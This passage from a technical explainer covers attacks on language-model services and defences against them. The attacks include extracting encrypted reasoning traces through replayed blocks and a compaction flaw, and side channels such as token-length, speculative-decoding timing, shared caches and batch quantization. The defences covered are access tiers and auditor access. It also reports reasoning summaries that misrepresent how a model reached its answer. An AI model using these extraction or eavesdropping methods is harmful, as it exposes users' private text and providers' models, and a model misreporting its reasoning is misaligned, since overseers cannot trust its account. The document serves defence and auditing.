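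The provider can also derive a separate key for each account from one master key, which would bind blocks to accounts and keep a leaked account key from exposing everyone else's traces. Separate keys would also make repeated nonces less likely. Green noticed that Anthropic's nonces appeared to be 12 bytes long and thought this was probably a bit too short. If a provider chose such nonces at random and sealed a billion blocks a day with one key, the chance of a repeat within a year would be about one in 1.2 million. That chance is small, but with common forms of AEAD, a repeat can reveal how two traces differ and help someone forge blocks.

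### Storing, deleting or showing the traces

A provider can avoid sending encrypted traces by keeping them on its own servers and giving the client a random identifier for each one. A published log would then contain no ciphertext, and the provider could make the log harmless by deleting the traces. Storage is probably affordable for a large company. At 40 kilobytes each, a billion traces a day kept for 30 days would take up 1.2 petabytes.

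This design doesn't rule out replay and extraction by itself, contrary to what Panfilov and colleagues write. A client can send an identifier from the wrong account or conversation just as easily as a block. The server still has to check the same facts, although it can look them up in its own records. Customers who don't allow the provider to keep their data can't use this design.

The provider could also delete each trace as soon as the model has answered, leaving nothing to replay. Some versions of the open-weight model Qwen allow this. Deletion suits separate questions better than long tasks, where the model would have to repeat much of its work.

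The paper also gives a reason to hide less. The researchers compared some of Claude's reasoning summaries with the decoded traces and found many of them misleading. For one mathematics competition problem, the summary described systematic work with triangles and coordinates, but the decoded trace showed that the model began by recognising the problem and stating the correct answer. A customer relying on that summary would think the model had derived a result it had probably remembered. The researchers suggest that providers could eventually stop encrypting the reasoning of older models so that more people can examine it. Those traces have less commercial value, though they could still contain personal data or harmful details that the model left out of its answer.

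### What the providers changed

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all acknowledged the researchers' report, and by August the attacks no longer worked. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, OpenAI stopped callers from replaying other users' blocks, strengthened the separation between organisations and model families, and added checks that hold back streamed text if it might expose reasoning. It had not yet extended the same protection to all copies of its models hosted by partner companies. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that, according to OpenAI, other AI models had the same weakness.

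The August repair missed one route to the hidden reasoning. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* describes how the security firm Xint recovered GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning through OpenAI's compaction feature, which turns a long conversation into a new encrypted item. The model that had written the reasoning also performed the compaction, so the server correctly decrypted the block. But older models could read the new item, and one of them revealed its contents. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 23 October and paid Xint $6,000.

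Complete mediation also has to cover features like compaction, so any item a service creates from a restricted block should carry at least the block's restrictions. A tester can check this by sending blocks with the wrong account, conversation, model or history to every feature that accepts them, then repeating the test on everything those features return.

OpenAI adopted most of the restrictions in the table with GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released on 17 November. The API now drops earlier reasoning if the client has edited the history, switched to a lower model version, or changed the user account or organisation, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*. Shortening a tool's output or summarising old messages counts as an edit. The request can continue without the old reasoning, but the answer may be worse and the model may use extra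 tokens repeating its work. OpenAI advises developers to change an instruction by adding a new one at the end instead of rewriting the original.

### OpenAI's tests before and after

OpenAI also measured how often automated attackers could extract hidden reasoning from GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and from GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. The attackers had no access to the models' internals, but they adapted their requests to the responses they received. The results combine attacks by six models, as IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展* reports. In one test, the attackers tried to extract reasoning from an earlier request, and in the other, from the current request.

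The last two columns of this table show how many attempts it would take on average to collect 10,000 traces if the success rates applied to each separate attempt:

| Reasoning from | Success, GPT-6 Astra | Success, GPT-6.2 Astra | Attempts before | Attempts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% | 18,500 | 5 million |
| The current request | 22.9% | 0.9% | 43,700 | 1.1 million |

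OpenAI ran these tests itself, so they show how the safeguards performed against its own attackers. A person who finds a method that those attackers missed could succeed far more often, at least until OpenAI notices. The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of training the new model to refuse extraction requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and restricting the blocks.

The restrictions on blocks can't explain the improvement for the current request, since the attacker can reach that reasoning without returning a block. Training and filters must account for most or all of that improvement. They probably contributed to the other result too, but OpenAI's figures don't separate their effect from that of the restrictions.

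Reasoning from the current request was the harder target before the changes but is now the easier one, so attackers are likely to turn to it next. Further restrictions on the blocks won't protect it. According to OKdiario, OpenAI is also applying some of the improvements to GPT-6 Astra, so customers who stay with that model are better protected than the first column of results suggests.

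## Timing, message length and shared caches

Providers use several techniques to make large models faster and cheaper to run. They send each token as soon as the model has produced it, reuse work from earlier prompts, use a small model to predict the large model's next tokens, and process several customers' requests together. Each technique can make the speed, size or exact numerical values of a response depend on private text.

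Two kinds of observer can exploit this. An eavesdropper, such as an internet provider or someone on the same wireless network, watches another person's encrypted traffic with the service and tries to infer what they are discussing. A caller has an ordinary account and measures the responses to their own requests to try to learn about the model or other customers. Eavesdroppers and callers mostly require different defences. For example, disguising the size of encrypted messages doesn't stop a caller, who can decrypt them, and giving each customer a separate cache doesn't stop an eavesdropper.

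### Token lengths in encrypted messages

Encryption adds only a small constant to a message's length. If a service sends each token in its own message, an eavesdropper can subtract the constant to get the token's length. For "I have an itchy rash", the lengths are 1, 5, 3, 6 and 5, counting the spaces. Some services resend the whole answer so far with each new token, and the differences in length between successive messages then give the same numbers.

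Many sentences fit the same lengths. *What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "She has a ... and a ...", where the missing nouns have four and five letters. There are 880 four-letter nouns and 905 five-letter nouns to choose from, which makes about 796,000 possibilities. To narrow them down, the researchers trained a language model to turn lengths into text. They used GPT-4's answers as training examples because AI assistants tend to reuse the same phrases. A second model reconstructed each later part of the answer, using the earlier guesses as context.

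In a test on 10,000 GPT-4 answers, the method identified the topic of the opening segment, roughly a sentence, 54.5% of the time and came very close to its wording 28.9% of the time. For whole answers, the figures were 38.0% and 5.5%. The paper's abstract presents the opening-segment figures as if they applied to whole answers. The test for identifying a topic was also lenient. In a warning about the harms of alcohol, for example, the researchers counted a reconstruction as a success when it had "sleep patterns" in place of "liver function".

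On real network traffic, the attack recovered the topic of 53% of opening segments from assistants in OpenAI's GPT marketplace, but only 17.7% of those from OpenAI's API, which sent tokens in pairs. Of the 16 services examined, only Google's Bard and GitHub Copilot showed no sign of the leak.

### Faster answers to easier questions

*Speculative decoding* speeds up a large model by having a small one draft the next few tokens. The large model can check several drafted tokens in one pass, which takes much less time than generating them one by one. It keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects and replaces that one.

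Suppose the small model drafts five tokens at 5 milliseconds each, and the large model takes 50 milliseconds to check them. Each round then takes 75 milliseconds. The answer grows by five tokens if the large model accepts the whole draft, but by only one if it rejects the first token. Predictable text can therefore arrive five times as fast as text the small model can't predict, and an eavesdropper can measure the difference.

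Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, looked for this difference in OpenAI's models. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 took equally long to answer easy and hard requests, while the April 2024 version answered easy ones twice as fast as hard ones. They then recorded GPT-3.5's traffic for two requests, one for the first 50 numbers and one for 50 random numbers, and used the timing of the answers to identify with 94.7% accuracy which request the user had sent.

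Telling two known requests apart is much easier than following a real conversation. On the ChatGPT website, Carlini and Nasr used timing and packet sizes to distinguish medical from programming questions about 80% of the time. When the answer could be in any of ten languages, they identified the right one 49% of the time, against 10% for guessing. The attack on GPT-3.5 stopped working after about a month, probably because OpenAI had changed how it ran the model, so an eavesdropper would have to keep collecting new examples.

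At first, the attack distinguished two requests to Claude 3 Opus only 60% of the time, because Anthropic's service sometimes put several tokens in one packet. But each token came in its own wrapper of about 150 bytes, so the packet's size revealed how many tokens it held. Once Carlini and Nasr corrected for the grouping, the attack succeeded 100% of the time. A provider that groups tokens should therefore put them in a single wrapper.

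An attacker who can add text to someone else's prompt can learn more, even without seeing the model's response. In a test with open models, Carlini and Nasr placed a secret number in the prompt. They then searched for a yes-or-no question about its first digit that the large model usually answered correctly but the small model always answered with "no". When the correct answer was "yes", the large model had to reject the small model's draft, which delayed the next token. With the best question, the timing revealed the large model's answer in 97.2% of cases.

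Speculative decoding can leak information even when every token is padded to the same size. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024) shows that packet sizes still vary with the number of accepted tokens, and reports identifying prompts with more than 50% accuracy under such padding. Turning off speculative decoding might halve the model's speed, and the total response time would still grow with the number of tokens. *Time Will Tell* (2024) uses this total to infer private details of a request, and notes that the signal comes from generating text token by token, which providers can't switch off.

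### Recognising a topic from packet sizes and times

Carlini and Nasr wrote in 2024 that all services had patched the token-length leak. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) of Microsoft found that packet sizes still disclosed a great deal. They tried to identify conversations about one sensitive topic, as a government watching its citizens might, rather than reconstruct the text.

Researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 models, along with up to 11,716 unrelated questions. They recorded the sizes and times of the encrypted packets, trained classifiers to recognise the topic from this data, and tested them on wordings that were not in the training data.

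A classifier's *precision* is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and its *recall* is the share of conversations about the topic that it flags. McDonald and Bar Or averaged precision over all levels of recall, which gives 100% for a perfect classifier and about 50% for guessing in this test. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models, and its lowest score was 71%, for Amazon's Nova Lite. Sizes alone were usually enough, while timing alone gave about 70% on average.

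They also project that if only one conversation in 10,000 were about the topic, an eavesdropper could find 5% to 20% of the target conversations with 100% precision for 17 models. That precision is uncertain because the published figures fit a test with about 2,340 unrelated conversations and no false alarms. A single false alarm would have meant a rate of 4.3 per 10,000 conversations. The eavesdropper would find the one real target among those 10,000 at most 20% of the time, so precision would have fallen to about 4% or less. McDonald and Bar Or themselves advise a conservative reading, but they also found that more training data made the attack stronger.

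Cloudflare began adding random-length text to each streamed token in March 2024, in response to Weiss and colleagues. OpenAI and Microsoft adopted similar padding only after McDonald and Bar Or contacted providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had fixes in place by August, Mistral by September, and Microsoft by October for the models it hosts on Azure. Other providers declined or never replied.

The padding lowered the score on Microsoft's GPT-4o mini only from 97.5% to 92.9%. McDonald and Bar Or think the remaining leak is probably too small to matter in practice with current methods, but that judgement depends on how rare the topic is in real traffic, and their test didn't reproduce that rarity.

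### Reusing the work on earlier prompts

When a model processes a prompt, it computes a set of numbers for each token and uses them again when it processes later tokens. In nearly all chat models, these numbers depend only on the token and the text before it. If two prompts begin with the same 4,000 tokens, the service can therefore store the numbers from the first prompt in a *KV cache* and reuse them for the second. This reuse, called a *cache hit*, shortens the wait for the first token of the response. If customers share the cache, a caller can infer from a fast response that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

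Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. They sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters from one account. They then used another account to send a prompt with the same first 95% and measured how long the first token took to arrive. For comparison, they took the same measurement for random prompts that nobody had sent before. They collected 250 measurements of each kind and tested whether the two sets could have come from the same distribution, accepting a false alarm rate of one in 100 million. Even the largest tests of chat models cost under $9.

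Gu and colleagues detected caching at eight providers. Seven of them shared a cache between unrelated customers, including OpenAI, though only for its embedding model. OpenAI and Anthropic shared chat-model caches only within an organisation, as their documentation said. Gu and colleagues informed the providers, and at least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between unrelated customers. OpenAI fixed its embedding service before publication.

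A timing test that finds no difference doesn't prove that there is no cache. DeepSeek's responses included the number of tokens read from the cache, so the researchers knew they were getting cache hits, but the response times showed no difference. If customers shared a cache, a caller could use a field like this to learn whether someone else had sent the same text, without measuring response times.

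From the same test, Gu and colleagues concluded that OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small is a *decoder*, the design that chat models use. OpenAI had never published this. Some embedding models are instead *encoders*, in which every token's numbers depend on the whole text. Changing the end of a prompt would change all of those numbers, so an encoder couldn't reuse the work on a shared beginning, but the OpenAI model did. A caller can run this test with one account, so separate caches don't prevent it.

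Cache hits also changed each number in the embeddings by about 0.0001 or less, so making all responses equally slow would not have hidden the hits. The researchers suggest that the changes may occur because the cache stores its contents at lower precision.

### How many measurements a cache test needs

Suppose the first token takes an average of 300 milliseconds after a cache hit and 400 after a miss, and network delays give both sets of times a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds. A caller who classifies any time under 350 milliseconds as a hit will be wrong 31% of the time, because that threshold is only half a standard deviation from each average.

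Averaging helps here as it does with noisy token scores. The average of n independent times has a standard deviation of 100/√n. To bring both kinds of error down to 1%, the threshold has to be 2.33 of these smaller standard deviations from each average, so the caller needs

n = (2 × 2.33 × σ / Δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation of one measurement and Δ is the gap between the averages. With both at 100, n is about 22. The table compares this with a longer prompt, where a hit saves more time, and with a service that delays each response by a random time of up to one second.

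| Situation | Average for a hit and a miss | Standard deviation | Error with one measurement | Measurements for 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 300 and 400 ms | 100 ms | 31% | 22 |
| A longer prompt | 88 and 400 ms | 100 ms | 6% | 3 |
| The example with random delay | 800 and 900 ms | 306 ms | 44% | about 200 |

The hit in the second row takes 22% as long as the miss, the ratio Addagada (2026) measured on a 7-billion-parameter open model in *Governing the KV Cache*. Short prompts are much harder to test because caching them saves little work. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, detection got close to guessing as prompts became very short.

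Random delay fails because it adds the same 500 milliseconds on average to cache hits and misses, so the gap between their average response times remains 100 milliseconds. Customers wait longer, and a caller can still detect the gap by taking about nine times as many measurements.

However, a caller can't get 22 clean measurements by resending one prompt, because the first request puts it in the cache and later ones will be hits whether or not anyone else has sent it. An auditor can avoid this by creating 22 different prompts, sending each from one account, and testing each once from another. A spy who wants to know whether a stranger sent a particular prompt usually gets only one clean measurement.

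Even a 1% false-positive rate is too high when few guesses are correct. If one guess in 1,000 is correct, about ten of every eleven apparent hits will be false. This helps explain why Gu and colleagues couldn't extract other people's prompts token by token. The cache match ends at the first wrong token, and they couldn't reliably detect a single extra cached token. They cite an earlier simulation that succeeded, but it ran without network delays, cleared the cache between measurements, and needed more than 200 measurements per token. The more realistic danger is that someone could guess the one unknown field in a known form, such as a diagnosis chosen from a short list.

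### Another customer's text in the same batch

In *Quantamination*, Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) found a common setting in which requests from different customers affect one another when a service processes them in the same batch, although they should not.

To save time, many services round the numbers passing through the model to one of 256 levels. In *dynamic quantization*, the service chooses the spacing of these levels while the model runs, using the largest and smallest numbers present:

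spacing = (largest − smallest) / 255

The problem arises when the service calculates one spacing for the whole batch. Suppose the smallest number is 0 and one of the attacker's numbers is 0.503. If the largest number in the batch is 2.55, the spacing is 0.01 and the attacker's number becomes 0.50. If another customer's text raises the largest number to 10.2, the spacing is 0.04 and the attacker's number becomes 0.52. This change carries through to the attacker's log-probabilities.

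The attacker can then run the same model, substituting one candidate after another for the other customer's token, until the log-probabilities match. Foerster and colleagues tried this on three small open models with up to 135 million parameters, using batches of one attacker and one victim. They recovered 99.6% to 100% of the tokens in the runs that finished. For the two general-purpose models, the attack tried about 1,000 to 1,300 candidates per token, and 88 of 100 runs finished within four hours on one model and 96 of 100 on the other. When the attack used a model trained on children's stories to recover news text, only 8 of 100 runs finished, because the model's predictions were little help in choosing candidates.

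These results show that the leak exists, but Foerster and colleagues didn't demonstrate it on a commercial service. The attack needs log-probabilities that match to within a millionth. When they sent one prompt 20 times to a hosted Llama model at temperature zero, the log-probabilities varied noticeably between runs. A service could also hide most of the signal they used by withholding log-probabilities or rounding them to the nearest 0.1.

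The unsafe setting was the default for one mode of vLLM, a popular program for running models, and for parts of the general-purpose libraries ONNX Runtime and PyTorch. Another serving program, SGLang, offered it as an option. Calculating a separate spacing for each token removes the leak entirely, is more accurate and can be faster, so providers have no good reason to keep the old setting.

### What the countermeasures cost

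Closing the other leaks adds more overhead. Where the table gives no measured overhead, the estimate is for a 400-token answer written at 50 tokens per second.

| Measure | Observer it hinders | Cost | What the observer can still learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Eavesdropper | Extra bytes in every message | Timing and approximate total length |
| Groups of five tokens | Eavesdropper | The first token arrives 80 ms later | Size and timing of each group |
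| The whole answer at once | Eavesdropper | The user waits 8 seconds for the first word | Total length and time |
| Dummy packets | Eavesdropper | Two to three times the traffic | Part of the original pattern |
| One message every 10 ms | Eavesdropper | 50% to 300% more traffic | Total time, and sizes unless padded |
| One message every 80 ms | Eavesdropper | Under 10% more traffic, 4 to 13 ms delay per token | Total time, and sizes unless padded |
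| Random delay of up to 1 second | Caller | Half a second per request | Hits and misses, after more measurements |
| Hits as slow as misses | Caller | Customers lose the faster response | Hits, if another field reports them |
| Separate caches | Caller | Repeated computing for shared text | Hits on the caller's own prompts |

Random padding hides the lengths of individual tokens better than the length of a whole answer. If a service adds between 0 and 15 bytes to each of 400 tokens, the total padding will be about 3,000 bytes, with a standard deviation of 92 bytes. An eavesdropper who subtracts 3,000 bytes from the total can estimate the length of an 1,800-character answer to within about 5%. Padding every message to the same size avoids this, although the number of messages still gives a rough idea of the answer's length.

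Grouping tokens worked well for most models in McDonald and Bar Or's simulations, but groups of five lowered the attack's score for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini only from 98.2% to 94.8%. The score for Gemini 2.5 Pro was still 84%, even though it already sent about 18 tokens at a time. Dummy packets reduced the score for GPT-4o mini to 93.3%. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) explains that such measures fall short individually because packet sizes, times and bursts are related, so a defence has to change the whole pattern. In its tests, rewording the prompts cut the accuracy of identifying which model someone was using from 93.2% to 69.5%.

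The best combination of defenses against eavesdroppers is probably to collect tokens into messages of equal size and send them on a fixed schedule. Carlini and Nasr's estimates suggest that most users would barely notice the delay if a message were sent every 80 milliseconds. People who discuss dangerous subjects may also prefer to wait for the whole answer, so a service should let them turn streaming off.

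Separate caches are the right defence against callers, but how much computation they add depends on whether the provider separates them by organisation or by user. Suppose an app has a system prompt of 3,000 tokens and 10,000 users who each send a 50-token question. With one cache for the whole organisation, the model processes the system prompt once and 503,000 tokens in total. With a cache for each user, it processes the system prompt 10,000 times and 30.5 million tokens in total. Unrelated organisations rarely send prompts with the same long beginning, so giving each organisation its own cache adds little computation, but users of the same app can still test for one another's questions.

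*Mirage* (2026) describes systems that try to avoid this choice by sharing only the parts of a prompt that aren't sensitive. Addagada proposes a simple way to do this. The service looks up cached text by its hash, so it can mix a different secret value into the hash for each user to stop identical text from two users from matching. If it adds the secret value only from the point where users' prompts begin to differ, everyone can still share the system prompt. Addagada estimates that this keeps 93% of the cache's benefit, but tested the defence only in simulation. The defence also depends on where the shared part ends. If an operator inserts a patient's record before that point, other users can still test for it.

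Providers should also check whether their response headers reveal processing time. Gu and colleagues could read the server's processing time in more than half of the APIs they tested, often from undocumented fields. Providers lose nothing by removing these fields, but callers can still time responses with their own clocks, which were almost as accurate in most of the tests.

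## Deciding who may receive which outputs

A bank that uses a model to sort complaints needs only text, but an auditor checking whether the same model has hidden dangerous abilities needs much more. If both receive the same outputs, the provider reveals either too much to the bank or too little to the auditor. The provider can avoid this by defining *access tiers*, classes of callers who receive the same outputs under the same conditions.

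### Six questions about each output

To turn least privilege into a procedure, the provider can go through its list of outputs and answer six questions about each one:

1. Which callers need it?
2. What can they do with it that they can't do with less?
3. What does the provider check about their identity?
4. How much may they receive, and over what period?
5. Who approves the grant and reviews it later?
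6. When does the grant end?

An output stays off unless someone can name a task that fails without it. If a task needs the output, engineers can look for the smallest amount that works. Suppose a translation company asks for 20 log-probabilities per token to flag doubtful passages. The provider can test one, five and 20 on the company's documents, and grant five if they catch as many errors as 20. Limiting the quantity also hinders copying. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a copied model's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the copier obtains.

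The default set of outputs should be small because a provider can add outputs later but can't take back what it has sent. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, distinguishes sharing AI software as information from lending it as a tool. People who receive information can keep it and pass it on, while a company that runs the tool on its own servers can withdraw access. He calls the second arrangement *structured access*, and it combines controls on how people use a model with controls that stop them from modifying or reproducing it.

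The default also has to keep the product useful. Shevlane describes how Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would write offensive text, so they published the model without the code that produces text from it. Users couldn't generate text until they found substitute code online, and then they could use the model without restriction, so withholding the code didn't separate good uses from bad ones.

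### A decision sheet for four tiers

Imagine a company that sells a reasoning model with a hidden dimension of 4,096 through a chat website and an API. It also works with outside researchers and lets auditors inspect the model in a secure room at its offices. Its decision sheet might look like this:

| Output | Public chat | Verified business | Vetted researcher | Auditor on secure premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
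| Text | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a note of which filter acted | Yes, also without filters or refusals |
| Reasoning summaries | Short | Short, with a list of actions | Same as businesses | Same as businesses |
| Token scores | None | 5 per token | 20 per token | All |
| Logit bias | None | Up to 50 banned tokens, without scores | Full, for up to 50,000 requests | Full |
| Full reasoning traces | None | 10 a month, for runs that went wrong | 500, in the company's own viewer | All |
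| Internal activations | None | None | Results of approved tests | All, but none may leave the room |

Every caller receives the model's text because the text is the product. Ordinary callers don't learn which filter stopped a request, since knowing could help them get past the filter, but a researcher who studies mistaken refusals needs that information. An auditor tests a version of the model without refusals, because a refusal hides whether the model could have done the task.

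Customers receive short summaries, but a business whose agent edits files also needs a list of the changes. Researchers and auditors see the same summaries so that they can compare them with the traces and check whether the summaries mislead customers.

Few chat users would need token scores. Businesses get the default of five scores suggested earlier, and researchers get a longer list because they may need to compare several possible answers. The auditor can inspect the whole model, so hiding scores from them would protect nothing.

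The chat website has no feature that needs a logit bias. Businesses mainly want to ban words, so they can submit a list of tokens to ban. Even this leaks a little, because a caller can ban the most likely token, see which one replaces it, ban that too, and so on. With 50 bans, they learn the order of at most 51 tokens per prompt, but they would need more than 4,096 to measure the model's width of 4,096 dimensions.

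Researchers who study how the model responds to small changes in its scores need the full feature. The limit of 50,000 requests is based on the attack on the last layer. To measure the model's width, the attacker needs scores for more than 4,096 tokens on more than 4,096 prompts, or about 16.8 million scores. A request that returns 20 scores gives 19 new ones, so 50,000 requests give at most 950,000 new scores. Eighteen researchers could still reach the total by pooling their requests, so whoever approves these grants has to add up the allowances.

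Full traces are valuable training material, so the public gets none. A business gets ten a month to investigate failures. The distillation experiments described earlier used 5,000 to 15,000 problems, and one business would need 83 years to collect 10,000 traces at this rate. A thousand fake businesses could collect that many in a month, so the limit depends on reliable identity checks. A researcher can use 500 traces to estimate how often summaries are misleading, with a typical error of about 2 percentage points. The auditor needs every trace because they may be looking for something rare, such as a plan to deceive.

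*Activations*, the numbers that layers pass to one another, need the most protection. In the four-token model from the section on the last layer, a caller who saw just the logits could recover W only up to an unknown matrix G. Someone who also sees the hidden vectors (2, 1) and (1, 3) can solve for W itself. Token A's logits were 2 and 1, so its row (a, b) satisfies 2a + b = 2 and a + 3b = 1, which gives a = 1 and b = 0. The same method works for any matrix in the model whose inputs and outputs are visible. A matrix with 4,096 inputs requires about 4,096 input-output pairs, and every token in a prompt supplies one, so the activations from a single prompt of about 3,000 words could reveal the matrix.

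For this reason, researchers in the sheet never receive activations. They submit a test, the company runs it, and they get the result. Auditors can study the activations directly, but only in a room they can't take a copy out of.

The company also has to decide what it checks and who makes the decision:

| Tier | Identity check | Who approves | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public chat | Email address, and an ID if the account looks suspicious | Automatic | When the user closes the account |
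| Verified business | Company registration and the ID of a responsible person | Security staff, for scores and traces | After a year, unless renewed |
| Vetted researcher | ID, employer and a written project plan | A panel with outside members | With the project |
| Auditor | ID, background check and declaration of interests | Security and legal staff, with an outside body for disputes | With the audit |

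The panel should include outside members because the company has a reason to refuse access to its critics. In response to the objection that structured access concentrates power in AI companies, Shevlane notes that the companies could let others decide who gets access, or that governments could regulate the companies.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic divide their users

OpenAI's Daybreak programme uses tiers to control which cybersecurity requests its models refuse. Many people who defend computer systems had faced high refusal rates, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In August 2026, OpenAI divided the programme into Daybreak Blue, for defensive work such as analysing malware, and Daybreak Red, which also covers authorised attacks on a customer's own systems.

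A month later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cyber skills, and then to extend access to Daybreak Blue. The testers included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to tell Fortune (2026) which organisations, so outsiders can't judge whether it chose them fairly.

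By November, Blue users still had to wait. OpenAI listed these rules in its overview of the programme:

| Model | No Daybreak access | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Normal refusals | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Normal refusals | Normal refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
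| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

Approval takes effect only after an administrator turns Daybreak on for particular staff or a named project, and on newer models each request must also specify it. A company can therefore reduce refusals for its security team without changing the chatbot its customers use.

Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must have a paid plan, pass an identity check and use a physical security key, and OpenAI can withdraw approval if they remove the key. For GPT-6 Cyber, an organisation must also register the network addresses from which it sends requests. These measures make a stolen account much less useful, but they don't show whether an approved person has permission to test a particular system, so OpenAI also relies on monitoring and signed statements from its customers.

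The restrictions also block some legitimate defensive work, as OpenAI acknowledged in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. A small hospital's security team with Blue access gets no more cyber help from Astra than the public does, even though attackers may have a comparable model from elsewhere. Starting with a small group is reasonable for a new and dangerous ability, but the harm to defenders grows with every month of delay.

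Identity checks are also spreading to ordinary accounts. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says users may have to show a government photo ID and take a selfie to reach certain capabilities or pass routine integrity checks. In SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), a spokesperson described a narrower purpose for a policy change that took effect in July, saying that it applied to a small number of flagged accounts and gave their owners a way to appeal.

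OpenAI requires organisations that use its API to verify an ID, and each ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days. This raises the price of reselling accounts in bulk but does not completely block it, contrary to the claim in Huxiu's *OpenAI与Anthropic要求用户验证身份，AI匿名时代终结* (2026). One ID can still verify about four organisations a year, so a reseller who pays 100 people to use their documents could verify about 400.

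### Routes around the check

The main API usually gets the most attention, but complete mediation also has to cover the routes that other companies or other teams run.

Cloud partners host copies of a provider's models and may use different controls. Callers select the Daybreak tier through a request setting on OpenAI's own API but through the model's name on Amazon's Bedrock service, so OpenAI has to keep two systems consistent. Fixes can also arrive late, as OpenAI's fix for replayed reasoning blocks did. A provider should run its tests from an ordinary account at each partner and launch a new output there only after they pass.

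Resellers create a different problem because the provider has checked the reseller, but the reseller's clients send the requests. Daybreak's ordinary terms forbid customers to resell access or build it into products for others. But TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that OpenAI lets partner companies offer their clients products that use the models. Partners can bring the models to defenders who would never apply for access themselves, but they have to identify those clients reliably.

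Suppose the imagined company lets a reseller give each client the allowance of ten traces a month. A dishonest reseller could invent 1,000 clients and collect 10,000 traces a month. The company therefore needs a limit on the reseller's whole account as well as on each client, and it should check a sample of the clients itself.

Older versions often keep more generous rules. For Daybreak models before GPT-6.1 Terra, an approved project that leaves out the request setting gets the highest tier available to it. From Terra onwards, such a project gets normal refusals. The older Chat Completions endpoint doesn't support Terra's reduced refusals, so every request there gets normal refusals too. Routes should fail this way, giving the least access to callers who can't show permission.

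A weaker model can reveal information that a stronger one is restricted from showing, as happened when cheaper models read out the encrypted reasoning of better ones. The decision sheet should therefore restrict the information itself, whichever model displays it. If businesses may see only ten full traces a month, traces displayed by any model have to count toward that limit.

Debugging tools are easy to forget because companies build them for their own staff. An engineer might create a page that replays a failed request and shows all its scores and reasoning trace. If support staff send the link to a business customer, that customer receives outputs reserved for auditors. The page should show only the outputs allowed by the customer's tier, even when an employee created the link. Data that a model sends to outside tools also needs checking. According to O'Shei, OpenAI now scans that data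 for hidden reasoning before it reaches the caller.

Identity checks are sometimes faulty. OpenAI found a technical error in its verification process for Daybreak Blue, removed access from the affected accounts and asked their owners to apply again. To do this, a provider must record which check each grant of access depended on. Otherwise, it would have to cancel every grant or leave the faulty ones in place.

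Even perfect mediation covers only one company's service. In October 2026, IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* relayed claims from anonymous sources that the two Chinese companies had turned to OpenAI's models after Anthropic tightened its defences. No public technical evidence confirms this.

### Why auditors ask for more

Restricting outputs to protect a model can also shield the company from scrutiny. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most outside evaluators have *black-box access*, which means they can send requests and see outputs but can't look inside the model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this access as the minimum for an informative audit.

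Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need to do more than query a model and see its outputs. An auditor who tries thousands of prompts may find failures but can't show that none remain. They also can't tell whether the model is safe or a filter is hiding its faults. With *white-box access* to the weights and activations, the auditor can calculate which changes to a prompt are most likely to cause a failure. They can also fine-tune the model on a few examples to see whether safety training has merely hidden a dangerous ability.

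Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter its users' political views. Black-box tests can find examples of flattery. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, the auditor would have much stronger evidence that the model doesn't adapt to the user's politics. Few large models would pass this test. The image experiments described earlier recovered almost everything about the input from a model's internals, and a model can store a fact without acting on it.

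Other evidence supports their conclusion more directly. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, cite an exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered the model's hidden objective, while a team with only API access did not.

In their own experiments, Goyal and colleagues measured how much each kind of access helps. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied three things: how far each one could see into the model, how many queries it could send, and how large it was. The value of seeing inside depended on the task:

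| Task | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Measure how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and a larger auditor |
| Detect a company that substitutes the answer to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Access to internal layers |
| Detect lies | 4 large language models | The first internal layer made available |

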